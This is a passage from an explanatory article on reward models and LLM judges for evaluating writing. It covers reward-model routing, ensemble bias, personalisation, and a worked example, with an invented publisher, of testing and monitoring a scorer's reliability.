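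Rubrics are more promising for the parts of professional work where experts agree on specific requirements than for creative writing. In ProfBench, experts agreed closely on whether a report met a given criterion. A rubric can set a minimum standard for stories, but choosing between two that both meet it still depends on a reader's preference.

### Choosing a reward model for each pair

If one reward model is good at judging mathematics and another at judging conversation, a developer could use each where it works best. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) train a router in two stages to choose among four reward models in this way.

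In the first stage, all four reward models judge about 50,000 labelled pairs, and the researchers record which ones chose correctly. The router uses a small language model to turn the prompt and both responses into a list of numbers, h, and each reward model has its own list, E. The product h · E measures how far to trust that reward model on this pair. Training uses pairs where one reward model was right and another wrong. A Bradley–Terry loss raises the product for the right one above the product for the other, in the same way that reward models learn to rank responses.

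The second stage runs while a policy trains with online DPO. For each reward model's list, the router keeps a range of plausible values and draws one at random. The reward model with the highest result labels the pair, so one with an uncertain record is still used occasionally. The router then updates its estimates from the policy's training loss, treating a lower loss as a sign of a good choice.

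The table shows each policy's win rate against its starting point, as judged by GPT-4, for the first three tests, and its percentage of correct answers for the last two.

| Who labels the training pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best single reward model for that test | 61.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| A majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
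| All four, with less weight on pairs where they disagree | 61.7 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 56.4 |
| The router | 63.2 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

The router scores highest on all five tests, and it runs only one reward model per pair, while an ensemble runs four. But its margins are small. On MT-Bench, its 2.5-point lead over the best single reward model amounts to two of the 80 questions. On GSM8K, its lead is 15 problems out of 1,319.

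The first-stage router's advantage also depends on having seen similar data. On new pairs from one of its training sources, it labelled 90.3% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the best single reward model. On RewardBench 2, which supplied none of its training pairs, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%. Wu and Lu removed every pair on which all four reward models were wrong. The router could not have chosen correctly on those pairs, so removing them makes sense for measuring its choices, but it also removes every error that the four models share. None of the tests covers creative writing specifically.

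The feedback in the second stage may lead the router to favour reward models that reward the policy's current habits, because the DPO loss is low when the policy has already moved towards the response that the reward model prefers. If a policy has begun to open every story with rain, a reward model that scores those openings highly will produce a lower loss than one that marks them down. Wu and Lu checked the router's labels by replaying pairs with known answers, and the second stage raised accuracy from 87.9% to 88.2%. But the set of pairs was fixed, so this check can't show what happens when the policy's habits change the pairs.

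Building some flexibility into a single reward model takes less computation. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) combines three ways of summarising a response: its last token, the average of all its tokens, and a weighted average that can concentrate on a few. The model sets the balance according to the prompt and the response. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RM-Bench from 67.3% to 71.1%. The smaller Phi-3.5-mini also became more accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1% on the hard pairs, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. On the easy pairs, where style favours the right response, its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 92.2%. The change seems to have made that model more dependent on style.

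### Why averaging cannot remove a shared bias

Averaging several reward models cancels only the errors on which they differ. Assume that each score equals true quality plus an error, that both have a variance of 1, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of c. The error in the average of N scores then has a variance of

c + (1 − c)/N.

Increasing N shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. By the formula that links correlation to pairwise accuracy, one such reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If the errors are independent (c = 0), averaging four models raises accuracy to 85%, and averaging enough models would bring it close to 100%. If the errors are correlated with c = 0.6, four models reach 78%, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 79%.

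Reward models may well share many errors, since 16 of the 20 leading models that Liu and colleagues examined had a common base model or very similar training data. Averaging the scores of several models doesn't remove an error they share. If four models each score a poem 0.5 too high because it is flattering, their average is also 0.5 too high.

Disagreement between the models won't reveal a bias they share either, because that bias makes them agree. A method that gives less weight to disputed pairs will still give full weight to a pair in which the models all wrongly prefer a flattering poem. On the English scripts in WritingPreferenceBench, 13 of 14 LLM judges scored below 50%, so a majority vote among them would probably have done badly too. A scorer trained on different data, such as professional writers' edits, is therefore a useful addition to an ensemble, even if it is less accurate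 on general benchmarks.

### Adding the reader to the input

All these repairs still give every reader the same ranking. A personalised reward model also receives information about the reader, u, and is trained on the score difference r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u). The information could be a stated preference, a list of the reader's past choices or an identifier for a reader in the training data.

Return to the population in which 60% of readers prefer ornate poems and 40% prefer plain ones, each choosing their favourite kind 88% of the time. A single ranking matches a reader's choice 58% of the time. If a new reader first compares three pairs of poems, the majority of those choices will reveal the reader's taste with probability

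0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 = 0.96.

A reward model that uses this information would match the reader's later choices about 85% of the time. Three comparisons are enough here only because there are two known tastes. Without that assumption, learning a person's taste can take far more data, such as the 2,000 ratings that each of two researchers provided for *TIGER*.

Personalisation can account for reasonable differences in taste, but it doesn't correct a reader's mistakes. If a lawyer prefers the smoother of two memos without noticing that its precedents are invented, a reward model trained on that lawyer's choices will score it higher too. The model could also learn to give flattery higher scores for a reader who responds to it. Whether a precedent exists doesn't depend on the reader, so the developer needs a separate check for factual errors.

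### The repairs compared

| Repair | Best evidence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a generative reward model on professionals' choices | People preferred the resulting stories to those from a policy trained with a scalar model 62.7% of the time | Thousands of expert labels and a written analysis for every comparison | Other readers' tastes and other forms of writing |
| Training on missing requirements | WritingBench score rose from 57.0 to 64.4, without human ratings | Low, because removing requirements creates the labels | Differences in quality between responses that meet every requirement |
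| Using a prompted LLM judge | Experts rated 95.0% of greetings excellent, compared with 94.6% for a trained reward model | A call to a language model for every response | The judge's own biases, and differences above its pass mark |
| Scoring against a rubric | Gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points on image tasks over rewarding the final answer alone | Criteria for each prompt, and a grader to apply them | Style, and anything the criteria omit |
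| Choosing a reward model for each pair | AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 63.2%, compared with 61.9% for the best single model | Several reward models and labelled pairs to train the router | Errors that all the reward models share, and unfamiliar tasks |
| Averaging or voting | 83.2% correct on familiar pairs, compared with 81.4% for the best member, but 85.6% and 87.7% on RewardBench 2 | Running every reward model on every pair | Shared biases |
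| Adding the reader to the input | A worked example in which matches rise from 58% to 85% | Choices or ratings from each reader | Errors that the reader does not notice |

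## How can one tell whether a score is good enough for a given decision?

A score is good enough for a decision if relying on it gives better results than the alternative, such as publishing a random draft or paying an editor to read every draft. A team can rarely tell this from published accuracies, because they were measured with other prompts, language models and readers, but it can find out by collecting several hundred comparisons of its own.

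Suppose a publisher needs 900 product descriptions for an online shop and 100 short stories for a magazine every month. A language model writes eight drafts of each, and the publisher wants a reward model to choose one (best-of-8). The publisher and its results are invented, but a real team could use the same calculations.

### Name the decision and the harm

The publisher should first write down what happens to the chosen draft and what harm a bad choice could do. An editor revises every story, so a poor choice wastes some of the editor's time. Product descriptions go online without anyone checking them, and a customer could be injured if one wrongly calls a glove heatproof. It may be enough for stories that the chosen draft is usually better than a random one, but for descriptions the publisher also needs to know how often the chosen draft makes a false claim.

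Ruling out a rare harm takes a large sample. If a share f of descriptions contain a false claim, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f = 3/n. After 300 descriptions with no false claims, the true rate could still be 1%, or nine a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 descriptions, again with no false claims. The publisher should therefore check every draft against the product's specifications and use the reward model only to choose among the drafts that pass.

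### Collect pairs from the real work

The test pairs should come from the language model and prompts that the publisher will use. For each prompt, the publisher draws two of the eight drafts at random, because the formula that converts accuracy into a best-of-n gain assumes random pairs.

The number of pairs depends on what the publisher wants to show. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an accuracy of p from guessing, at the 5% significance level, it needs about

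n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]² pairs.

| True accuracy | Pairs needed to distinguish it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Estimating the accuracy takes more pairs than showing that it exceeds 50%. The publisher needs 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 323 pairs for a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points around 70%. It needs that many for each kind of writing, so it collects 323 pairs of descriptions and 323 of stories.

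These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same prompt tend to share difficulties. If the publisher took five pairs from each prompt and the results within a prompt had a correlation of 0.2, 323 pairs would give only as much information as about 323 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 179 independent ones. Taking one pair per prompt avoids this loss.

Published tests are often much smaller. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) describes a carefully blinded comparison in which annotators saw the responses in random order and judged overall quality separately from how well they followed the instructions. But the comparison had only 30 pairs, each judged by one annotator. If readers really preferred one kind of response 60% of the time, a test of that size would detect the preference less than one time in five.

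### Choose the labellers and measure their agreement

Different groups of readers can give opposite labels. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned models on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing 62% of the time. Lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases. The publisher therefore has to decide whose preference matters before it collects labels. In this example, the magazine's editors label the stories and experienced copywriters label the descriptions.

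At least two people should label some of the pairs independently, because their agreement limits the accuracy that the test can measure. Suppose each editor picks the better story with probability a, where "better" means the one that most editors would prefer. If their errors are independent, two editors agree with probability

A = a² + (1 − a)², so a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If they agree on 80% of pairs, a = 0.89. Even a perfect reward model would match one editor's labels only 89% of the time. A reward model with a true accuracy of t would have a measured accuracy of

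m = ta + (1 − t)(1 − a),

so a measured 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 76%. If three editors labelled every pair and the majority decided, the labels would be right 96% of the time.

The calculation is approximate. If editors share a weakness for smooth prose, they will agree more often and the formula will overstate how reliable they are. The formula also treats all pairs as equally hard. If editors always agreed on half of the pairs and on 60% of the rest, overall agreement would still be 80%, but the limit would be 86% instead of 89%.

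The limit is also uncertain if only a few pairs have two labels. For LegalRewardBench, Huang and colleagues measured agreement of 79.2% on about 67 pairs, 5% of the total. The 95% interval for that agreement is roughly 70% to 89%, so the limit for a single annotator's labels could be anywhere from 81% to 94%. The best judge's score of 86.9% could therefore be close to the limit or well below it. The benchmark's labels are probably more reliable than one annotator's, because a student and an automatic scorer had to agree on each.

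### Report each kind of writing separately

Suppose the publisher had instead sampled 400 pairs in proportion to its output, 360 of descriptions and 40 of stories, and the reward model had ranked 302 of the description pairs (84%) and 18 of the story pairs (45%) correctly. Its overall accuracy would be 320 / 400 = 80%, which looks good even though the model may do worse than chance on stories.

The 40 story pairs are too few to show whether the score is good enough, because the 95% interval for 18 out of 40 runs from 31% to 60%. The smallest genres in WritingPreferenceBench have the same problem. Reporting the genres separately would reveal the gap, but only a larger sample of stories would show how serious it is.

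Averages also depend on how much weight each task gets. Malik and colleagues give the six domains of RewardBench 2 equal weight, so the best model in their published table averages 84.1. Weighting the domains by their number of prompts would raise this to 88.7, because the model does best on the larger domains. Neither average would show how well the model does on a publisher's own mix of work.

A judge that is good at one kind of long document can be poor at another. In tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with experts 78% of the time on the content of scientific surveys, 58% on creative writing and 46% on the insight in clinical reviews. Giving it a rubric raised its agreement with experts from 59% to 72% on one set of research reports, but lowered it from 78% to 61% on survey content. For each kind of writing, the publisher should test the exact prompt and settings it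 plans to use.

Suppose the reward model is tested on the full sample of 323 pairs of descriptions and 323 pairs of stories. It ranks 258 of the description pairs correctly (80%, with a 95% interval from 75% to 84%) and 197 of the story pairs (61%, with an interval from 56% to 66%), so it clearly does better than guessing on both.

### Change features that should not matter

A reward model may rank the test pairs correctly for a bad reason, for instance because the better descriptions happen to use bullet points. To look for such shortcuts, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten leading reward models on RewardBench pairs altered in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They added quotation marks, introduced typos, paraphrased both responses and made changes specific to code, mathematics and safety.

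Accuracy often fell sharply, sometimes to below 50%. In one case, swapping the formats of the correct and wrong answers in the mathematical pairs cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes. Such shortcuts can therefore also lead a developer to choose the wrong reward model.

The publisher can make the same change to both drafts in each of its own pairs and count how many rankings flip. Accuracy could stay the same despite the flips, because 40 correct rankings might become wrong while 40 wrong ones become correct. The publisher can also change only one draft in each pair to measure how much the feature adds to the score.

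If bullet points raise a description's score by 0.6 standard deviations without making the description better, and four of the eight drafts use them, the highest-scoring draft will have bullet points about 73% of the time instead of 50%. The publisher could fix this by removing the formatting from every draft before scoring it.

Testing a score with paraphrases needs more care when the responses are stories, because a paraphrase can make the prose better or worse, so a changed ranking might be correct. Wu and colleagues used a language model to write their paraphrases and acknowledge that it may not have preserved the exact meaning. Safer changes include replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones, using a different symbol for scene breaks or adding "Here is your story" at the top. To test for a length bias, the publisher could add a paragraph that repeats what the reader already knows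 and check that the score does not rise.

A score should fall when a text is made clearly worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes a simple check in which a judge compares an intact story with a poor alternative, which is either the same words in random order, the first sentence alone or a story written for a different prompt. The researchers used the shuffled version to decide whether a judge was competent. In a pilot, asking which story was "better" worked but asking which was "more creative" did not, so the wording of an LLM judge's instructions needs testing too. For product descriptions, the publisher could change the stated material or size and check whether the score falls.

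Developers can also train a reward model to ignore irrelevant changes. Wu and colleagues trained one to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On the Chat Hard category, accuracy on altered pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Together, these changes reduced the average loss of accuracy from altered inputs from 16.6 points to 8.7.

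### Compare the picks with random picks

Accuracy on pairs does not show how good the highest-scoring drafts are. To find out, the publisher takes 194 new prompts for each kind of writing, generates eight drafts for each prompt and picks the one the reward model scores highest. Editors or copywriters then compare this draft with a random one from the other seven. They see the two in random order and don't know which is which.

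If quality and scores are roughly normally distributed, the publisher can use the pairwise accuracy to predict how often the chosen draft should win, then compare that prediction with the result.

| | Descriptions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random pairs | 80% | 61% |
| Predicted wins for the chosen draft | 87% | 66% |
| Actual wins, out of 194 | 163 (84%) | 106 (55%) |
| 95% interval for actual wins | 79% to 89% | 48% to 62% |

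The reward model clearly works for descriptions. For stories, the result is compatible with no benefit, and the whole interval lies below the prediction. One explanation may be a rare fault that the model scores too highly, like flattery in the harbour poems. Fein and colleagues' reward model showed a similar gap between its accuracy on fixed pairs and crowd workers' preferences.

Labellers should also record whether they would publish each draft, because a draft can win a comparison and still be bad. The test takes 617 judgments for each kind of writing: 323 on random pairs, 100 second labels and 194 blind comparisons. At 10 minutes for a pair of stories and 2 minutes for a pair of descriptions, both kinds together take about 123 hours. A publisher short of time could start with the blind comparison, which is most relevant to the decision.

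### Set the bar before seeing the results

How good the score needs to be should depend on what the publisher would do without it. If it would publish a random draft, a small but reliable improvement may justify generating seven extra drafts. The publisher might require the lower end of the 95% interval for the blind comparison to exceed 50% for stories and 60% for descriptions, because nobody edits the descriptions. Under that rule, it would use the score for descriptions but not for stories. It should choose these thresholds in advance, so that nobody lowers them after a disappointing result.

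A score that would replace a person's judgment has to meet a higher standard. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that uses at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining annotators. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators. The paper suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high.

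That test requires the same people to label every item, which may be impractical for a publisher that uses many freelancers. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect at least three human labels for each item.
2. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
3. Measure agreement among the three labels on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.
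4. Replace one human label per item with the model's label, and measure agreement again.
5. Repeat this many times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, agreement falls by less than 10% of the original disagreement.

If agreement among three editors is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04, so agreement must reliably stay above 0.56 after the replacement. About 100 items are often enough, but tasks with only two possible labels, such as choosing between two stories, need more.

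Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt. One of the datasets consisted of photographs with known correct labels. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer.

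The test is less useful when people barely agree. The allowance grows with disagreement, so a model that labels at random can start to pass when human agreement falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which for two equally common labels means that people agree on 60% of pairs. Agreement was below that level in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs. A publisher whose editors agree so little should first decide which editor's taste to follow.

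A score can be useful even if it is less accurate than a person's judgment. A reward model with 65% accuracy would probably be a poor substitute for an editor, but the drafts it picks could still be better than drafts chosen at random.

### When to ask a person

The gap between two scores can indicate when a ranking is unreliable, as it did for the reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained. Useful thresholds differ between models, so the publisher has to find its own. To do so, it could group its 323 pairs of stories by the size of the gap.

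| Gap between the two scores | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 130 | 67 (52%) |
| Medium | 110 | 67 (61%) |
| Large | 83 | 63 (76%) |

For stories, the publisher might then use the score only when the highest-scoring draft has a large lead, and have an editor choose in other cases. Because it picked this threshold after seeing the results, it should repeat the blind comparison on new prompts with similarly large leads.

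The rule will also send more stories to editors than the table suggests. If scores are normally distributed, the two highest-scoring of eight drafts differ by about 0.57 standard deviations on average, half the average gap between two random drafts. To save time, the editor could read only the drafts with scores close to the highest, although this would be risky if the model overrates drafts with certain faults.

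A small gap isn't always a problem, since the two drafts may be equally good. Nor does a large gap make a choice safe. If the reward model gives a big bonus for flattery, a flattering draft may have a large lead. The publisher should therefore also ask a person when:

- a draft makes a claim that nobody can check automatically and that could cause harm if false;
- the request is for a kind of writing that the test did not cover, such as a poem;
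- a second scorer trained on different data strongly prefers another draft.

A low score is a poor reason on its own to involve an editor, because it may only reflect the prompt-dependent offset c(x).

### Keep checking after launch

A reward model that passes can become less useful when the publisher changes its language model, its prompts or its products. The publisher can't detect this from the reward model's own scores, so someone or something else has to judge the chosen drafts.

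The simplest method is to continue the blind comparison. Each month, copywriters could compare the chosen draft with a random one for 50 descriptions, for a total of 200 comparisons in four months. If the publisher runs a significance test every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should confirm a bad month with a new sample before acting.

An LLM judge from a different family can check far more drafts, but its own errors distort the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for them. Let q₁ be the share of good drafts that the judge accepts, q₀ the share of bad drafts that it rejects and p the share of all drafts that it accepts. The estimated share of good drafts is

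θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose copywriters label 100 good and 100 bad drafts, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and rejects 70% of the bad ones. If it then accepts 78% of 1,000 new drafts, the corrected estimate of the share of good drafts is (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 80%. If it accepts 72% in a later month, the estimate is 70%. A 6-point fall in the judge's acceptance rate therefore means a 10-point fall in the estimated share of good drafts.

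Even with the correction, the judge is less informative than people. The 95% margin of error for the 80% estimate is about 9 points, because the copywriters' 200 labels give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates. If the copywriters had instead labelled 200 of the new drafts directly, the margin would have been 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues show that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad drafts must be right at least 85% of the time to give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough.

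The judge is more useful for detecting changes. If its error rates stay the same, most of the uncertainty about them cancels when the publisher compares two months. In the example, the 10-point fall has a margin of error of about 6 points. The correction also remains valid when the share of good drafts changes, unlike some other methods that Lee and colleagues examined. But it relies on stable error rates, and a new language model may write bad drafts that the judge more often mistakes for good ones, so the publisher should collect new labels when the model changes.

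Monitoring should also include whole batches of text, to catch habits like ChatGPT's goblins. Counting repeated phrases in a month's output takes little time.

The publisher also needs a new test if it changes how it uses the score, for example by generating 64 drafts instead of 8 or by training the language model to raise the score.
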